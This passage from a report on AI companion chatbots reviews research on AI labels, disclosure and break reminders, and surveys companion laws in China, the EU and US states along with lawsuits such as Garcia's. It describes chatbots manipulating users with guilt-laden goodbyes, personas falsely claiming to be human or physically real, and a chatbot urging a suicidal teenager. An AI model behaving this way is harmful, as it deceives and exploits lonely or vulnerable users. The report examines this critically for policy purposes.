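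| Study | What people rated | People | Effect of an AI label instead of a human one (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, one of nine studies | Empathy of a reply to their own situation | About 800 | 0.34 lower |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 700 | 0.27 lower |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to a partner | 334 | About 0.24 lower |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality and emotional empathy of relationship advice | 500 | 0.26 and 0.21 lower |
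| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | The same | 641 | No clear effect |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Empathy, satisfaction and benefit of a session | 187 | No clear effect |

The two null results only weakly contradict the others. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, ratings were slightly lower with the AI label on every measure, but the differences didn't pass the researchers' strict statistical test. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a small sample and didn't check whether people believed the label. An AI label probably makes people feel a little less understood and less close, at least at first.

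For Denise, though, these experiments make the wrong comparison. They compare people who think they are talking to an AI with people who think they are talking to a human, and she has never thought Callum was human. A label can hardly weaken her bond with him by telling her what she already knows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study is a better guide because it tested labels on people who already knew they were talking to an AI. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly they felt towards the chatbot. Their chatbot was arguing about policy, however, so the result may not carry over to a companion.

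### Is a weaker bond a good thing?

A label that made Denise feel slightly less close to Callum would protect her if he was replacing other people in her life, but otherwise it would take away some comfort. In the Harvard experiments on loneliness, feeling heard helped explain why a companion made people less lonely, and the AI label made Yin and colleagues' participants feel less heard.

None of the label experiments followed people long enough to show whether they turned to friends instead, so the experiments can't settle which effect matters more. Researchers would need to measure both closeness and whether people turn to friends.

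Martin's case is simpler, because he had never agreed to take comfort from a chatbot at all.

A label may also have much of its effect before a conversation begins. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between a caring reply from a human and one from an AI, both truthfully labelled. People chose humans more often, although they rated the AI's replies more highly when they chose the AI. Honest labelling at sign-up might therefore lead some people to look for human company first, though it can't do that for someone who has nobody else to ask.

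### Prompting a break

A break prompt differs from a reminder that the companion is an AI. Denise might not have noticed that she's been chatting for two hours, but she already knows that Callum is an AI.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of either message with people using real companion chatbots. The closest evidence is a trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people became slightly less lonely after losing access to their AI assistants for two weeks. But software enforced that break, so the result doesn't show that a pop-up would persuade companion users to take even a short one.

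A chatbot could also undermine a reminder to take a break. In the Harvard experiments on goodbyes, many people kept chatting when the chatbot played on their fear of missing out, even after a pop-up had told them their time was up. A company that shows users break reminders should make sure its chatbots don't then ask them to stay.

A companion chatbot company could easily test these messages by randomly assigning existing users to get a break prompt, an identity reminder or neither for three months, then recording whether they closed the app, how soon they came back and how they felt that night. It would need to analyze the results for isolated users separately, because a small average benefit could hide serious harm to a few of them.

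### The case against repeated reminders

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

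People in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband, told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. The user recognised that it wasn't human but still grieved when an update made it colder.

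Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder might therefore make Denise more willing to talk. Kleinert and colleagues' results give this argument little support. Students who thought their partner was an AI revealed no more about themselves, wrote less and felt less close. But they had only just met the partner, so the argument could still hold for an established companion.

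More worryingly, reminders may hurt people. Someone who gets support from a chatbot may also be sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder could bring up that sadness when they feel most alone. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as though there was no one else. The participant felt this without being reminded, so the comment is evidence that awareness can hurt, but it doesn't show how much a reminder would add.

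A reminder can upset people even when it tells them nothing new. A widow, for example, knows that her husband is dead but would still not want a phone notification about it every three hours.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is suicide. They fear that telling users a companion can't be reached in this reality could encourage some to think of leaving this reality, and point out that a young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot. That message is a reason to be very careful with people in crisis, but it isn't evidence that a reminder caused the death or that reminders make suicidal thoughts more common.

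They argue from related research and don't present their paper as a test of reminders. According to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, they want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best.

### Who might still need them?

The case against reminders is about people who know the companion is software. It is much weaker for a nine-year-old who thinks a character lives somewhere, or for an adult whose memory is failing. These users may need to hear the truth more than once, in words they understand, though no trial has shown how often. The case doesn't apply at all when a chatbot has just claimed to be human, because the company then has to correct the false claim.

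Some researchers think that other adults need repeated disclosure too. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion-like chatbots, argues that users see minds in fluent chatbots so naturally that a single notice may not prevent attachment. In the month-long British trial, people who talked to warm chatbots became more inclined to think that AI was conscious. But users can accept the reminder "I am an AI" and still think that the AI has feelings.

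The review suggests giving reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they could do the most harm. Neither side has tested its advice. The right timing probably depends on what the user believes, which a reminder on a timer doesn't take into account. A man confiding in a chatbot he thinks is a woman he will meet on Saturday needs to be told the truth immediately. Denise, crying after a bad call, doesn't need to hear that Callum is software.

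### Better forms of disclosure

Answering truthfully when users ask whether they are talking to an AI avoids most of this problem, because the answer comes when they want to know. It also has no downside for people like Denise. Even in a role-play, the chatbot should step out of character to answer, then offer to go back to the story. But some people never ask, and a model instructed to pose as human may lie.

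A company can also stop the persona from claiming a body or a location. This works for people who overlook labels, and it might also affect attachment. In another part of Kleinert and colleagues' research, students who believed their partner was human felt closer after deep conversations when an AI had written the answers (4.48, versus 3.85 when people had). The AI's answers, all about the lives of invented students, were more self-revealing, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more. What a persona claims about itself could therefore matter at least as much as its label, though this is tentative because the researchers used only twelve sets of answers.

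The strictest version of this rule would take away Callum's Aberdeen childhood, which Denise knows is fiction and enjoys. A narrower rule would let a persona have a fictional past but never let it offer to meet, give a real address or insist that it is physically real. Companies should use the strict version for children and for people who seem confused.

That requires the company to notice when a user is confused. A user might ask several times whether the companion is real, plan a journey to see it, or mention getting lost near home. The company could respond with a plain notice in its own name and pause the romance until the user shows that they understand. Software will sometimes mistake role-play for confusion, but asking an unnecessary question is worth it if doing so can prevent a journey like Wongbandue's. Monitoring intimate chats for signs of illness also raises privacy concerns,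 so the company should use what it finds only for this purpose.

None of these measures would tell Denise what the company wants from her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this could be the most useful thing to disclose. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they weren't noticeably angrier and didn't cut the conversation short.

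A companion app could similarly disclose whether the company instructed or trained its chatbot to prolong conversations. An AI label doesn't address some of the ways chatbots can pressure users to keep talking. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study constantly asked its user to reassure it that she loved it. If Denise knew that the company had rewarded such requests, she might find them easier to ignore.

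Political persuasion in one short chat is very different from fourteen months with Callum, however, and people may stop noticing a disclosure they see every day. A company could also describe its aims misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Removing an instruction to discourage goodbyes would be better than disclosing it.

Users also need to know that the company can change or end the companion. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* points out that the law has hardly addressed companions like Replika if the company discloses at sign-up that they are artificial, even though some have lost their personality after updates, with no explanation to users. The company that runs Callum could tell Denise before she pays that it may replace the model behind him, how much notice it will give, and what she could take with her. Sign-up is the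 best time to tell her because she can still decide how much to rely on him. A monthly reminder that he might disappear could make her anxious without giving her anything she could do about it.

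## What does the law require?

Disclosure is the most common legal requirement for AI companions. China, the European Union and several American states require companies to tell at least some users that they are talking to a machine. Fewer restrict emotional manipulation, and hardly any have rules about how a chatbot relationship should end.

The table lists the main rules as of 5 December 2026, plus California's new rules for children, most of which take effect in July 2027.

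| Jurisdiction | Is emotional manipulation illegal? | Must the company disclose the AI? | What if the user leaves or the service closes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, if it damages the user's relationships or leads to harmful decisions | Yes, to everyone, with extra reminders | The chatbot must let the user go, and the company must announce a closure |
| European Union | Yes, if it is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, unless it is obvious | No companion rule, but general consumer law covers some changes |
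| California, all users | No specific rule | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | No rule |
| California, children, from July 2027 | Yes, for a list of tactics | Yes, repeatedly | The chatbot must not discourage breaks; no rule on closure |
| New York | No specific rule | Yes, to everyone, and again every three hours | No rule |

### China

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) translates the title of the Chinese rules as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools unless these also involve that kind of interaction. Callum, Denise's companion, would plainly count, but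 it is less clear whether a work assistant that somebody confides in every night would.

One of the two bans in Article 8 that bear on manipulation covers flattering users excessively, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. Translators disagree about how these three parts relate. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) separates them with "or", so excessive flattery alone would break the rule. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), describes a sequence in which the flattery causes the dependence and the user's relationships suffer. On that reading, a regulator would have to prove all three parts, and the research on loneliness suggests that damage to relationships would be hard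 to prove.

The other ban covers emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own lawful interests. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) gives improper steering of purchases and investments as examples. If Callum pleaded with Denise until she renewed a subscription she had decided to cancel, the company might well be violating this ban. A plea that took up one minute of her break probably wouldn't violate it.

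Article 19 deals more directly with the moment a user tries to leave. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A FOMO hook sent in reply to "log off" breaks this rule. It's less clear whether "my break's over" counts as a request to leave the service, though companies would presumably prefer that it didn't.

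In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a Legal Affairs Reference interview about China's Measures, the governance researcher Xin Yanyan cites foreign findings that chatbots use guilt to prolong conversations users are trying to end. The interview does not show whether the drafters had those findings in mind.

Article 18 requires a company to tell every user that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must repeat this in a pop-up or something equally prominent. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the duties that start only when a user seems dependent, but in the full translation it applies to everyone.

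A company that followed the summary would therefore send Denise no time reminder until it decided she had a problem. The difference also matters for the argument about whether reminders hurt people. The two-hour message is about time and needn't mention that Callum is software, while the pop-up does mention it and goes to the people critics of reminders worry about most.

Article 20 requires companies to tell users before they stop a service. If they can't, they must publish an announcement promptly. The article sets no minimum period, so a day's notice might satisfy it. It also refers to stopping the service, so it probably doesn't apply when a new model makes a persona unrecognisable. But Article 10 makes companies set safety requirements for upgrades and terminations, and regulators could use it to ask for more.

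Under Article 16, users can also copy and delete their chats, and a company can't pass them to a third party without the user's clear agreement unless another law allows it. The consent requirement would have made the Character.AI sale much harder to arrange, because the sale depends on moving chats without fresh consent.

Companies must also collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration and get in touch with that person if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. Children under 14 need a parent's consent even for the human-like services that the Measures allow minors to use.

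The fines are low. Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. A company that refuses, or whose breach is serious, may have to stop the service and pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the breach endangers someone's life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The Measures give users a complaints procedure but no right to damages.

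The Measures give extra protection to minors and elderly people, but not to an isolated 46-year-old. 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise them in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion, and want regulators to consider mental condition too. That would target the protection better, but companies would have to learn a good deal about their users' minds to provide it.

### American states

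California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like replies, meet social needs, and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

The company must display a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test, and advises companies to consider disclosing anyway, since users can sue.

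The reasonable-person test works for Denise, who needs no notice, but poorly for someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was confused. A law meant to protect people like him shouldn't depend on whether an alert person would have been misled. Under this test, a company could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the small "AI" label, and his family could reply that the chatbot's claim to be real might fool a reasonable person too.

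A company must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required companies to give the notice to all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that. The legislature dropped this requirement for adults.

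SB 243 also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The statute has no rule about manipulation or closing a service.

New York's law is simpler and slightly older, in force since 5 November 2025. At the start of an interaction, companies must tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human, though companies needn't do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Denise would therefore get regular reminders in New York and possibly none in California. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the law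 gives users no right to sue.

### Adam's Law

California went much further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law in memory of Adam Raine. OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine had been using, supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the statute, which restricts some of the behaviours that researchers have found in companion apps. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. It mustn't claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, express romantic interest, or claim to understand the child because of a special relationship. It also mustn't flatter excessively, encourage the child to rely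 on it for emotional support, or ask for purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

A plea such as "I exist solely for you" would violate several of these rules. A FOMO hook is less clearly a violation because it doesn't mention breaks. But it does discourage the child from taking one, and a regulator could cite the Harvard experiments to argue this.

By default, a child's chatbot must not store past conversations for use in later ones or send push notifications. It must also limit the child to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Little evidence supports the memory rule so far, since the month-long British trial found almost no effect, but that trial included only adults.

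Under the statute, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Some press coverage made the rules sound stricter. Lecher, for example, writes that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

Adults benefit from Adam's Law only incidentally. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections, and it can't relax the default limits until it actually knows that a user is an adult. Few companion companies will want to cut off paying adults after an hour, so most will presumably check ages. Once Denise's company knows she is 46, the law will no longer stop Callum from telling her that she is leaving too soon.

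Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Eichen and Leong report that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that most of the new duties start on 1 July. On the face of the text, California will therefore have no reminder rule for children for those six months, though companies could continue the reminders voluntarily.

Public prosecutors can enforce Adam's Law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can sue. Independent auditors will also check whether companies comply. These audits could matter more than the lawsuits, because a family can rarely find out how a company trained its chatbot.

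Other states have followed. Washington's HB 2225, which applies from January 2027, forbids companies to use chatbots that feign distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

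### Federal bills and the FTC

In October 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it would also require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, compared with every three hours in New York. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue in federal court over defective ones. Neither bill would require companies to notify adults before shutting down a companion.

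In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to demand information for studies. The answers could lead to enforcement, but the inquiry doesn't impose any rules.

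The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company whose chatbot told customers it was human would be an obvious target. Manipulation without a clear lie is harder to challenge. An unfair practice has to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and under the agency's policy since 1980, emotional harm alone ordinarily isn't enough. A case would therefore be stronger if a chatbot's pleas cost users money than if they only caused distress.

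### The Garcia case

The best-known American lawsuit over a companion chatbot rests on ordinary liability law, which applied to chatbots before these statutes existed. It concerns Sewell Setzer III, who began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from other people and gave up basketball. In February 2024 he told the character that he could come home to it. The character urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

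Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She argued that Character.AI was a defective product, that the company had been negligent, and that it had failed to warn families of the danger.

The defendants replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, because users have a right to receive speech even if no human wrote it. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to accept this argument at that stage of the case. She let the product liability claims go ahead only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

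The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. She also didn't hold that chatbot output can never be protected speech. Han Kun draws the more modest lesson that a company can't count on defeating a product liability claim just by pointing out that AI generated the content.

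Courts will find it hard to separate design from expression in manipulation cases. Rewarding a model for keeping people in the chat is a design decision, but when the model then says "please don't leave," the company will argue that a court can't punish it for those words. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the reward, though they would need internal documents to prove it existed.

No higher court has decided the question in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, including the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had also died by suicide after using the app. The companies didn't disclose the terms. Character.AI's bankruptcy that October automatically paused most private lawsuits against it, so anyone still suing has to wait along with its other creditors.

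Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, and other families sued that November. The Raines' complaint extends Garcia's argument from apps sold as companions to a general assistant. It alleges that features such as memory, human-like empathy and constant agreement made their son dependent on ChatGPT.

### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if significant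 harm is likely.

A single manipulative goodbye would almost never meet that standard, because keeping Denise for another minute isn't significant harm. But the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could consider how a year of such goodbyes had affected her sleep, her job or her savings. The regulator would then have to separate the effects of heavy use from the reasons for it, which researchers have struggled to do.

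A company might also argue that its chatbot's pleading wasn't "purposefully" manipulative because the model picked it up in training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines weigh against that defence, and the Act covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody intended that effect. Courts haven't yet tested the defence in a case about a companion chatbot. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far more than China's 200,000 yuan.

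Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI from the first interaction at the latest. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Companies are exempt if it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the chatbot is an AI. This exemption is close to California's test and has the same weakness, though if a product is intended for people of a particular age or with a disability, the preamble tells companies to take that into account. The Act doesn't require repeated reminders.

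The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with its rules for high-risk systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The amendments kept the ban on manipulation and the basic duty to disclose. Most companions aren't on the high-risk list. Han Kun reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add them, which would impose duties such as risk management and human oversight.

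The Commission has also been working on a Digital Fairness Act to tackle dark patterns and addictive design across consumer products. It could cover manipulation that falls short of "significant harm", as most manipulative goodbyes do. It isn't law yet, and companies would normally get a transition period even after the EU adopted it.

### Italy and Replika

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data. It used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and didn't need the AI Act. Because a chatbot can't answer without processing what the user writes, the order in practice meant switching off Italian users' companions.

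In 2025 the authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not properly explained what it did with the data, and had no effective way to check users' ages. Boles reports that the app was still banned in Italy in September 2026.

None of those violations concerned manipulation. Privacy law did not let the authority tell Luka how to treat users who were already attached to their chatbots, and it did not require a last conversation or a gradual ending. Users kept the general right to a copy of their personal data.

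### Does any Western law treat the abrupt end of a companion as a harm?

None of the American companion laws described here requires a company to give users notice before it closes, and neither does the AI Act. They deal with what a chatbot might do to someone who is using it, so Denise's company could close tomorrow without notice and not break any of them.

EU consumer law comes closest to regulating abrupt changes to companion chatbots. Under the 2019 directive on digital content, a company that supplies a continuing digital service can change it only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for the customer, the company must normally give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can cancel within 30 days. This right to cancel doesn't apply if the company lets the customer keep the old version at no extra cost. The rules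 can also cover free services that people get in exchange for their personal data.

If Denise lived in Dublin and an update turned Callum cold, she could argue that he had become noticeably worse and ask for a refund for the rest of the year. The company could avoid the refund by letting her keep the old Callum. The directive treats the loss as a fault in a purchase, so Denise would get perhaps $40, and her grief would not affect the amount.

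Adam's Law might give children some protection. From July 2027, a company will have to assess the risk of severe emotional harm before it releases a substantially modified chatbot. Before a change like GPT-4o's replacement, the company could consider how children attached to the old model would react. But the law covers only harm caused by a child's *use* of the chatbot. That might include harm from a persona that turns cold and rejects a child, but probably not harm from one that vanishes.

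An American adult who loses a chatbot companion would have to rely on general law, and a claim would have poor prospects because the terms of service usually favour the company. Product liability covers injuries caused by products, so it would be an odd fit for harm caused by losing one. A user who bought a lifetime subscription might recover some of the price, especially if the company had advertised the service as permanent.

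A company therefore has more to lose by keeping a risky companion running, which may bring a lawsuit like Garcia's, an investigation or a fine, than by removing it overnight, which brings angry posts and some refunds. New safety rules will encourage more sudden withdrawals like Luka's unless they also cover how companies end these relationships.

A duty to give users notice need not make companies hesitate to withdraw a dangerous chatbot. China's Article 20 lets a company that can't warn users in advance tell them promptly afterwards, so it can still switch off a dangerous companion the same day. A right to damages for grief might well make companies hesitate, and courts would struggle to put a value on the loss.
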